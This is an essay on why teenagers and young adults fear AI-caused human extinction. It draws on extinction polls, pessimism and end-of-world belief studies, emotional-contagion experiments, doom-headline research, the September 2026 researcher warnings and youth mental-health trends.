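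Teenagers can reason about the AI they meet in daily life. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how adolescents experience AI, reports that their concerns included who is entitled to put other people's images and personal information into AI systems. One teenager objected to automating activities that "shouldn't be automated", though not to automation in general. These are considered opinions, but they are about consent and work, and someone could hold them without having thought about an AI takeover.

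A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could ask a few hundred people aged 16 to 24 to write down how AI might cause human extinction, and then the best reason to think it won't. Graders who didn't know how frightened each person was would score both answers. A few multiple-choice questions could check whether participants knew the argument or only the version in films, for instance by asking why an AI system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. The right answer would be that it couldn't achieve the goal if it were off, and a wrong answer would be that it would be afraid to die. The participants would also rate their distress about AI catastrophe and say where they had heard about it.

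The researchers would need to test calm young people as carefully as frightened ones. If neither group could state the arguments, the calm would be no better founded than the dread, and both might come from temperament or friends. Nadia and Owen would get similar scores despite feeling very differently, and Kirsty would score badly. Nobody yet knows how many frightened young people resemble Owen and how many resemble Kirsty.

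## Whether the dread is part of a wider pessimism

When Kirsty describes her fear, she moves from a video to jobs to a war. Anxiety or a settled belief that the future will be bad could equally explain this. Either can occur without the other, since a pessimist may be calm and a nervous student may lie awake before an exam she fully expects to pass.

Pessimism about the world also differs from pessimism about oneself. The Life Orientation Test, the best-known questionnaire on pessimism, measures how people feel about their own future, with statements such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". Many people would score as optimists on it while expecting disaster for humanity. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that a quarter of Americans think climate change is at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, yet few believe it will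 harm them greatly. The teenagers Pew surveyed were likewise gloomier about what AI would do to society than about what it would do to them.

If pessimism about the world explains young people's fear of AI, those who fear AI should fear other catastrophes about as much. Asteroids and alien invasions make the best comparisons, because young people have no better evidence about either than older people do.

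### Nine ways for humanity to end

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine possible causes of human extinction. The percentages are now dated, but few other polls have asked about AI alongside so many unrelated dangers. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about human extinction from any cause. It then asked how likely each cause was to lead to extinction and, unless the person thought that impossible, how concerned they were about it.

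| Possible cause | Very or somewhat concerned | Were under-30s more concerned than over-65s? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | No |
| World war | 66% | No |
| Pandemic | 53% | Not stated |
| Climate change | 52% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| AI | 46% | Yes, 60% against 30% |
| Act of God | 42% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
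| Global inability to have children | 31% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Alien invasion | 25% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |

People who feared one of these things tended to fear the others. If the nine answers were unrelated, the share of people concerned about all nine would be the product of the nine percentages, which is less than 0.1%. YouGov found 10%. Likewise, fewer than 0.3% would have been concerned about none, but YouGov found 17%. (Nuclear weapons and world war overlap, but counting them as one danger only raises the expected shares to 0.1% and 0.8%.) Some general tendency must have influenced the answers. It could be pessimism, anxiety, or just a habit of giving the same answer all the way down a list.

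A wider pessimism leaves much of the fear of AI unexplained. Of the 46% of adults who were concerned about AI, at most 10 points, or a little over a fifth, came from people who were concerned about everything. Only 25% of adults feared an alien invasion, so at least 21%, or nearly half of those who feared AI, must have feared AI but not aliens. These people were distinguishing between dangers, at least roughly.

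### Young and old in 2023

Twice as many under-30s as over-65s told pollsters they were concerned that AI would end humanity. But before the pollsters mentioned AI or any other cause, 62% of the under-30s and 29% of the over-65s had already said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Young people were also more concerned about most of the possible causes. The gaps were similar for asteroids and aliens, although young people had not heard worse news about asteroids than older people had. The difference between the generations therefore seems to have had little to do with AI.

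This explains why the young feared AI more than the old did, but not why people of all ages considered AI a much greater threat than aliens. A theory of young people's dread needs to account for both.

General pessimism doesn't easily explain the poll's results on nuclear weapons and world war. A general pessimist should expect those too, but young people were no more concerned about them than older people. Memories of the Cold War may have given older people an extra reason to worry, which offset the extra pessimism of the young. But the poll can't test that explanation, and it is easy to find one like it after seeing the results.

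The published age comparisons also describe groups rather than individuals, so they don't rule out that one set of young respondents feared AI and a different set feared asteroids. The clustering of fears among adults in general makes this unlikely.

Careless answers could explain some of young people's greater concern, especially about aliens. YouGov surveys volunteers who sign up online, and young volunteers can be unreliable. Pew researchers reported in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) that 12% of under-30s in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If 12% of the under-30s in the 2023 poll had said they were concerned about everything without reading the questions, and the rest had shared the views of the over-65s, 38% of the under-30s would have been concerned about AI. The actual figure was 60%, so carelessness on that scale would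 account for about 8 of the 30 points between the two age groups.

YouGov found that the generations differed more in how concerned they were than in how likely they thought extinction was. Among under-30s, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of over-65s, a gap of 17 points. The gap in concern was 33 points. The ten-year figures alone don't prove much, because the ratios between the age groups are about the same (2.3 for likelihood and 2.1 for concern). But the gap in likelihood narrowed over longer periods, so young people seem to have differed from older people more in how soon they expected extinction than in how sure they were that it would happen.

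The generations differed more in their concern than in their expectations, which suggests that pessimism isn't all that separates them. The extra concern might be anxiety, but it might also arise because the young have longer to live. If everyone agrees that the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, someone with 60 years left has an 11% chance of being alive when it happens, and someone with 12 years left has a 2.4% chance. The younger person can be much more concerned without being more pessimistic or anxious. Remaining lifespan can't fully explain the difference either, because it matters as much for nuclear war as for AI, and because both generations have nearly the same exposure when a question covers only the next ten years.

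### What later polls add

The closest thing to a repeat is an August 2025 YouGov poll with a different format. It gave 1,128 American adults a list of 11 causes and let them choose up to three as the most likely to bring about human extinction, so the answers show how people rank the dangers. The limit of three removes most of the effect of general pessimism, since someone who expects everything to go wrong can't choose more causes than anyone else. The youngest and oldest groups both chose about two on average.

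When people had to choose among threats, under-30s were still more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose AI (21% compared with 11%). They were also more likely to choose climate change (49% compared with 26%), but less likely to choose asteroids (13% compared with 24%) or pandemics (20% compared with 31%). Only 2% of each group chose aliens. The extra fear of asteroids and aliens that young people had reported in 2023 disappeared when they had to choose, but their extra fear of AI did not. This is the best evidence here that their fear of AI reflects more than general pessimism, although with a few hundred people in each group, the real gap for AI could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

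In British polls, the share of people who chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction was 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022, then jumped to 17% in 2023. YouGov noted that no other cause rose that year. The share choosing nuclear war had jumped similarly a year earlier, from 43% in January 2022 to 61% in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, while YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged. People's choices followed the news, since people who were merely gloomy would have had no reason to pick nuclear war in March 2022 and AI in 2023.

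A defender of the pessimism explanation could reasonably reply that people's overall pessimism may stay fixed while its object changes depending on the news. If Britons had seen AI as a new danger on top of the old ones, more of them should have expected extinction, but in 2023 they were no more likely than the year before to think an extinction event probable. This measure could miss small increases in concern, though. In January 2022 only 9% of British adults thought such an event likely in their lifetime, and someone could raise their estimate from 1% to 5% and still answer "very unlikely".

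The tables for that January poll, from YouGov (2022), also show that young Britons were gloomy before most of them had given AI any thought. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 13% expected an extinction event in their lifetime, compared with 4% of people aged 65 and over, though the young were answering about a longer period. The response to the pandemic had lowered confidence in humanity's ability to survive such a threat among 33% of the younger group, twice the share in the older group. Yet the young were hardly more likely to choose AI as a cause, at 10% against 8%. Something else, such as the release of ChatGPT and the warnings that followed, had to happen before their pessimism turned to AI.

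In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics. Younger people named climate change more often.

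If dread of AI is part of a wider pessimism, people who name AI as a danger should also tend to name other dangers. Elsey and Moss looked for such links and found none they considered robust enough to emphasise. Their format makes links hard to find because people could name only three causes, so naming one made naming another less likely. To allow for this, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times, keeping the number of times people named each cause and the number of causes each person named, and checked whether any two causes appeared together more or less often than in the shuffled data. Shuffling accounts for the limit, but it can't show what people would have named if they had been allowed a fourth cause. Elsey and Moss say that asking everyone to rate every risk would give a better test.

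### Beliefs about the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure beliefs about the end of the world. They tested it in six pilot studies and gave it to 1,409 Americans who belonged to five religious groups or to none. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

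The questionnaire has 25 statements and covers five things: how soon the end will come, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to believe that the end was God's doing and to see it more positively, as a step towards something better, so a person can expect the world to end soon without being a pessimist. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people use "the end of the world" to mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation rather than extinction.

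After answering these questions, each person read about one randomly chosen type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and rated how severe it was. The technological risks included AI and disinformation. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and more strongly supported extreme measures against them, such as spending a tenth of the country's output or imposing martial law. People who expected God to end the world were less willing to support such measures.

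*Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived severity. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, compared with about 0.2 between temperament and fear of AI in other studies. This doesn't prove that pessimism matters more than anxiety, because the two figures measure different things and the higher one combines five predictors. But *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) adds that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism. Among equally neurotic people, those who expect the end soon still see more danger, as one would expect if pessimism and anxiety are separate.

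The study has two weaknesses as evidence about dread of AI. First, only about 280 people rated technological risk, and they rated AI together with disinformation, which hardly anyone expects to end the world. Second, each person rated only one type of risk, so nobody can tell whether those who found technology frightening would have said the same about supply chains or pandemics.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age, as the polls would suggest, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. But the participants' average age was 50, so the study is better evidence about differences between the middle-aged and the old than about students. StudyFinds reports that the beliefs were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

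### Liberals and conservatives

Comparing liberals and conservatives is another way to look for a general outlook behind the fear of AI. In 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45% respectively. By September 2026, YouGov found, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives.

An anxious temperament can't explain a change like that, because liberals' temperament did not change that much in three years. Politics also can't explain the age gap in 2023, when young people were already twice as concerned as older people but liberals were no more concerned than conservatives.

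The division extends to other questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. It also extends to subjects other than AI. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war*, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a nuclear war within ten years. People tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party governs it, and Democrats have been out of the White House since January 2025. Some of the rise among liberals may therefore reflect a wider pessimism that has little to do with AI.

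The rise in liberals' concern could also reflect distrust of the people in charge of AI and nuclear weapons, which is a more specific and relevant belief than general gloom. To tell the two apart, pollsters would need to ask liberals about asteroids again. If their concern about asteroids had also risen by 19 points since 2023, general gloom would be the obvious explanation.

The August 2025 poll does not necessarily contradict all this, even though 18% of Republicans and only 12% of Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. Democrats may be very concerned about AI but have chosen other threats first, since 56% of them used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Elsey and Moss suspected something similar when supporters of Reform, a right-wing British party, were the most likely to name AI.

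Researchers have also linked ideology to low mood among the young. *The politics of depression* (Gimbrone, Bates and colleagues, 2022) compared about 86,000 American final-year high school students surveyed between 2005 and 2018. Depressive feelings rose in every political group after about 2010, and most among liberal girls. Young liberals had therefore been reporting lower mood for years by 2023, when YouGov found that liberals still weren't more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's figures cover liberals of all ages, so the comparison is loose, but low mood evidently did not produce the fear on its own and at most made some people readier to adopt it later.

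### When pessimists are right

Someone who fears AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change may be right about all four. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, covers several causes that researchers consider plausible and describes both nuclear weapons and AI as novel threats. Having several of these fears is therefore not in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

A pessimist who judges each danger accurately should fear some far more than others. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of various existential catastrophes over the next century. He put AI at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites his estimate for asteroids of about 1 in a million. Ord's estimate for AI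 is controversial, but even someone who thinks it a hundred times too high should fear AI a thousand times as much as asteroids. In the 2023 poll, 46% of adults were concerned about AI and 37% about asteroids. Even allowing for how loosely feelings follow probability, those figures are much too close for most people to have based their concern on anything like Ord's numbers.

A single sound belief can also lie behind several fears. Associated Press' *Despair over future fuels political anxiety for college students* (2026) gives examples from Michigan State University, where reporters met a 21-year-old who had failed to get an internship in three years and a 20-year-old who planned to emigrate after government cuts affected the environmental work he wanted to do. Many of their classmates worried that the political system was no longer able or willing to improve their lives.

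Economists disagree about how far this gloom is justified. Kevin Corinth co-wrote a 2024 study that found Generation Z is on course to be wealthier than the generation before it, though he understands its worries. Kathryn Edwards thinks young people are right about much of the economy, and points to 5.6% unemployment among recent graduates. Unlike either view of the economy, the belief that governments are failing bears directly on whether AI will kill anyone, because avoiding a catastrophe from AI probably depends in part on competent governments, as it does with nuclear war, pandemics and the climate. A student who has concluded that governments can't cope therefore has a reason to worry more about all four.

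That reason doesn't apply to alien invasions, and hardly applies to asteroids. In 2023 the gap between the generations was wide for aliens and narrow for nuclear war, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of governments had caused young people's greater concern. So the reply that pessimists may be right about each danger fairly defends some individuals, and perhaps the liberals who have changed their minds since 2023, but it doesn't explain well why the young feared AI so much more than the old did in that year.

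It takes a minute to compare one young person's fear of AI with her fear of other disasters. Nadia, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, would say that asteroids hardly worry her, and could explain why. If Kirsty is as sure that an asteroid will kill us as she is that AI will, then her fear has very little to do with AI in particular, even if she has been right about the job market.

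## Whether the dread spreads from person to person

Kirsty mentioned a video before she mentioned jobs or a war. She may have learned something from it, or picked up little more than the speaker's mood. People pick up fears from one another in several ways, only some of which give them grounds for the fear.

### Contagion, testimony, argument and amplification

In the early 1990s the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson defined emotional contagion as an automatic tendency to copy another person's expressions, voice, posture and movements, and so to feel what that person feels. A student sitting next to a terrified friend may tense up before the friend has mentioned AI. Psychologists have since disagreed about whether the process is automatic. *Emotional Contagion*, a paper about social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that early researchers treated it as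 unconscious imitation, while later ones thought people could be aware of it and control it.

The value of testimony depends on whether the speaker is likely to know, but it hardly matters who makes an argument, because the listener can check the steps herself.

The social amplification of risk is a broader idea, from a 1988 paper by Roger Kasperson and colleagues. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause a public outcry while more serious ones get little attention. They proposed that news of a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of which can amplify or weaken it. The public reaction then has further effects, such as new laws, which make more news. Amplification can occur alongside the other three, since people can amplify a feeling, testimony or an argument. People pass on true warnings as well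 as false ones, so amplification isn't necessarily a mistake.

Headlines have both played down and played up AI researchers' worry about extinction. Intelligibberish's blog post about a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is titled *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), which doesn't follow from the result, because the 3% leaves out researchers whose second-biggest worry was extinction. *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a round-up of warnings on the news site Zeteo, presents nine experts as thinking AI could kill us all very soon, but one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was.

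Three questions help to tell how a particular fear arrived.

| How the fear arrives | Does it come with reasons? | Does it matter who is speaking? | Does it fade when exposure stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | No | Closeness matters, expertise doesn't | Yes, probably within days |
| Testimony | Only that someone who should know believes it | Yes, both their knowledge and their honesty | The belief shouldn't, unless the speaker loses credibility |
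| Argument | Yes | Hardly at all | The belief shouldn't, unless she meets a good reply |
| Social amplification | Sometimes | Prominence and repetition matter most | Often, as the news moves on |

The third question needs care, because most fear fades with time whatever its source. If Kirsty stayed off social media for a fortnight, she would probably feel better even if the video had contained an excellent argument. Somebody would have to ask her separately how she felt and what she now thought would happen. If her fear and her expectation of harm had both gone, contagion would be the likelier explanation.

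Contagion and testimony also overlap. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* describes theories of social appraisal, in which people judge an event partly by how others react to it. Airline passengers do this when they look at the flight attendants during turbulence. An attendant's fear is evidence of danger because attendants know what ordinary turbulence is like, while another passenger's fear is almost no evidence. Similarly, a student can learn about AI's risks from someone's fear alone if that person is in a position to know about them.

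### The Facebook experiment

The best-known evidence that feelings spread online is a 2014 study by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For a week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each time a feed loaded, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. The control groups' feeds left out posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

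People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which means that a random user from the group with fewer positive posts would be less positive than a random user from its control group about 50.6% of the time.

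Kramer and his colleagues argued that even tiny effects add up on a site as large as Facebook, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about Facebook, but an effect this small can't explain why one student has stopped sleeping. The researchers also counted words rather than measuring feelings, and someone whose friends have had a bad week may hold back her own good news out of tact. A month of videos about the end of the world could have a much stronger effect than a week of slightly gloomier posts on all subjects.

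The users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, and Cornell University's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it. After a public outcry, the journal published an "expression of concern" about whether people had been able to give informed consent or opt out.

*Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a paper on social media and resilience, describes the effect as robust and says that later researchers have replicated it on several platforms. That overstates the evidence if "replicated" means repeating the experiment, which nobody seems to have done on anything like the same scale. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, chose not to alter what people saw, for ethical reasons. They observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week in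 September 2014 and found that people tended to post negative tweets after seeing more negative content than usual, and positive tweets after seeing more positive content. But people who follow each other are often alike and hear the same news, so two friends who are both upset about an election needn't have caught the feeling from each other. Ferrara and Yang's statistical model could account for only some of this.

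*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used data from millions of Facebook users to show that people post gloomier messages when it rains, and that their friends in dry cities do too. Rain in Chicago can hardly affect the mood of someone in Phoenix except through a friend in Chicago. For each person the rain affected directly, the researchers estimate that it altered the posts of one or two others. This looks much larger than Kramer's result because it is a total for all of a person's friends. For someone with 150 friends, the effect on each friend is about 1% of the direct effect on that person.

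Feelings seem to spread online, though each person has only a weak effect on any other. None of these researchers measured fear of AI. To test whether it spreads, they would need something comparable to rain in the earlier research, which would frighten one student about AI without reaching her friends directly. They could randomly choose a few students from each of many friendship groups, have them watch a talk on AI catastrophe, and question their friends two weeks later. If the friends had become more distressed but were no better at explaining why AI might be dangerous, the distress would have spread without the reasons for it.

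### What doom headlines do to readers

The best experiments on AI itself are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one study.

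Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. The headlines were about existential risks from AI in one group, immediate risks in another and benefits in the third. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in how dramatic it was.

Five doom headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. When people in the third study used a scale from 1 to 10, ratings rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

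Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of 10, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the larger third study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher. Whatever they had read, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that these results count against the idea that each person has a limited amount of concern, but points out that doom stories might still divert funding or regulators' attention.

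Hoes and Gilardi measured people's assessments of risk, not their distress. In their question about capability, they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone could give a higher answer without expecting a catastrophe. They asked about feelings toward AI in the second study, but their article gives no result for that question. It also gives no results by age, and they balanced their samples for ideology and gender. The data are public, so somebody could probably check whether younger readers reacted more strongly.

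In the first study, the doom headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds as much as for existential risk. (The third study showed a smaller rise of 0.12, which may have been chance.) In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who read an upsetting news story about a death gave higher estimates for many other causes of death, even ones unrelated to the story. This suggests that a bad mood made dangers in general seem greater. Doom headlines may have had the same effect, or they may have convinced readers that AI is more powerful than they had thought, which would be a good reason to expect more harm of every kind from it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask about a risk unrelated to AI, such as plane crashes.

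The headlines were soberly written and didn't come from anyone the readers knew. The studies therefore tested the effect of news coverage and leave open whether hearing from a frightened friend would affect people differently.

### The warnings of September 2026

Events this autumn came closer to a natural test. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of working on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

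Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to that post, less than an hour and a half later. According to Zeteo, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's feelings were common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his job had been to prevent such a catastrophe. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon.

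Tens of millions of people may have seen these warnings directly. By 10 September X had counted 24 million views of Coxon's post and 40 million of Hubinger's, although one person can account for several views. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who stopped in the street while scrolling through the posts on her way home from taking her children to school. The warnings that frightened her came from named insiders and reached her through a feed that favours alarming posts. If her children noticed her fear that evening, they could have become frightened too without seeing or hearing the warnings.

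If young people mainly catch their dread from one another, their fear should have risen sharply in a week like this and fallen once the news turned to other topics. If they were responding to testimony, the rise should last and should be larger among people who trust the speakers. If their dread comes only from anxiety and pessimism, it should have changed little, except that anxious people are easier to alarm.

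### Polls before and after

Attitudes to AI in general hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of American adults said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in late September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in March (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). But if Ipsos asked about 1,000 people each time, chance could easily produce a three-point change.

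These results rule out a general panic about AI among American adults, in which fear of one thing turns people against everything connected with it. They are much weaker evidence about fear of extinction. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and also think its successors may kill her, so she could become far more afraid without changing her answer about daily life. The March poll has no figure comparable to Quinnipiac's 73% who were concerned about human survival.

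The number could be that high without a wave of warnings, though. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them very concerned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise from that level after the September warnings. In the United States, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Most people who gave worried answers this autumn would probably have given them last autumn too.

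YouGov's question about AI ending humanity comes closest to a repeated measure. If moderates' level of concern fell between that of liberals and conservatives, about half of all adults were concerned in September, up from 43% in June 2025. These figures don't show how much of the rise came before Coxon resigned. However, Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), based on interviews in June, shows that young adults' worry about AI in general was already rising before the resignation.

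The divide between liberals and conservatives doesn't look much like simple contagion. Conservatives were no more concerned in September than in 2023, although the warnings were on every major news channel. The Express Tribune reported that President Trump had dismissed the warnings. It also covered a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September in which 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. People seem to take their view of the danger partly from those they already trust. But contagion among friends could also produce this divide if conservatives mostly have conservative friends, so the polls can't show which explanation is right.

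Britain went through a milder version in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The share who named AI as a likely cause of extinction jumped, and YouGov found that 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI and robots, 20 points more than a year earlier. That November, during an international summit on AI safety, newspapers were again full of warnings of doom. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, about the same as in an earlier poll, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The warnings had changed what people said about the danger and what they wanted done about it more than they had changed what people first thought of when AI came up.

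None of these polls followed the same young people from August to October, and most of the published figures don't separate out the young. It is also too early to know whether any rise has lasted. A pollster could find out by asking September's questions again next spring, with enough people under 30 and a question about distress.

### Catching panic or hearing a warning

Someone who thinks young people are catching a panic could point to another result in the Politico poll. Of the 2,064 adults polled, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%, and Hinton had called 10% reasonable, so a person who simply believed them should have called the risk moderate or significant. The question was about what AI could eventually do, which allows for a higher answer than a ten-year forecast, and some respondents will have answered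 carelessly. Even so, many respondents were evidently more certain than the best-known experts they could have been listening to.

The people giving the warnings, however, seem to have held their views for years. Christiano has worried about AI for a long time, and Turner had worked on its risks professionally. Researchers can frighten one another, and people who work in the same few offices don't form their views independently, but their fear didn't come from a viral thread in September. Many of them also own shares in companies that their warnings could hurt, which makes the warnings more believable. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers doubted that he and his colleagues would do it, with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public.

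Most Americans don't seem to think the warnings are a trick. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders sincerely believed what they said about the danger, and 26% thought it was marketing. That is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in those leaders, since a person can distrust their assurances that AI is safe and still believe their warnings that it might kill people. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned about survival, so at least 47% of adults must be concerned even though they don't generally take the leaders at their word.

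A student who gets her testimony from a feed still doesn't see a fair sample of experts. Researchers who agreed with Coxon replied to him, while those who put the risk at 1% had less reason to write and would have had fewer readers. She can end up with too high an estimate of the risk even if everyone she reads is honest and well informed. Surveys are a better guide. The support for a slowdown that Sandle reported suggests that many informed people are worried, but the typical expert's estimate is well below the ones that went viral.

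She should also ask what the researchers are in a position to know. Flight attendants have learned when to be afraid because they have sat through hundreds of bumpy flights and seen the planes land. Hubinger has no such experience to base his 10% forecast on, because superintelligence has no precedent, and equally expert people give very different forecasts. She has much better grounds for believing him when he says that his own company doesn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe, because working on that plan is his job.

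## Whether mental-health trends fit the explanations

Young people's anxiety and depression rose through the 2010s, before most of them had given AI any thought. In the United States, both have fallen since about 2022, while young adults' concern about AI has kept rising. Their dread of AI could still be mostly general anxiety, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why concern about AI rose as anxiety fell.

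### Anxiety and depression since 2010

Four sets of surveys cover most of the period. Every two years, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks American high school students in its Youth Risk Behavior Survey whether they felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks in the past year that they stopped some usual activities. The federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health measures how many people aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year. The Healthy Minds Study screens American college students for depression and anxiety, using the GAD-7 for anxiety. In England, the National Health Service has estimated how many young people probably have a mental disorder.

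| Group and measure | Early figure | Peak | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US high school students, persistent sadness or hopelessness | 30% (2013) | 42% (2021) | 40% (2023) |
| US 12- to 17-year-olds, major depressive episode | 8% (2010) | about 20% (2021) | about 15% (2024) |
| US college students, depression symptoms | 25% (2015–16) | 44% (2021–22) | 34% (2025–26) |
| US college students, anxiety symptoms | 21% (2015–16) | 37% (2021–22) | 30% (2025–26) |
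| English 17- to 19-year-olds, probable mental disorder | 10% (2017) | 26% (2022) | 23% (2023) |

The rise among high school students was much steeper for girls. Roll Call's *CDC* (2023) reported that the share of girls who were persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, while the share of boys rose from 21% to 29%. The overall share dipped in 2023, but officials still called it "concerningly high" (Langreo, *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement*, 2024). It fell again by 2025, though CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) describes the trend since 2015 as still upward.

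The other American surveys also show improvement over the last few years. ABC News' *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (2026) reports that major depression became less common among adolescents between 2021 and 2025, with similar improvements among people aged 18 to 25. Boston University's *Severe Depression, Anxiety, Suicidal Thoughts Continue to Decrease Among College Students* (2025) reports that severe depression among college students fell from 23% in 2022 to 18% in 2024–25. The rate has since fallen to 16%. Whitford's *Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly* (2026) reports that more than four in ten students now count as flourishing, the highest share in a decade.

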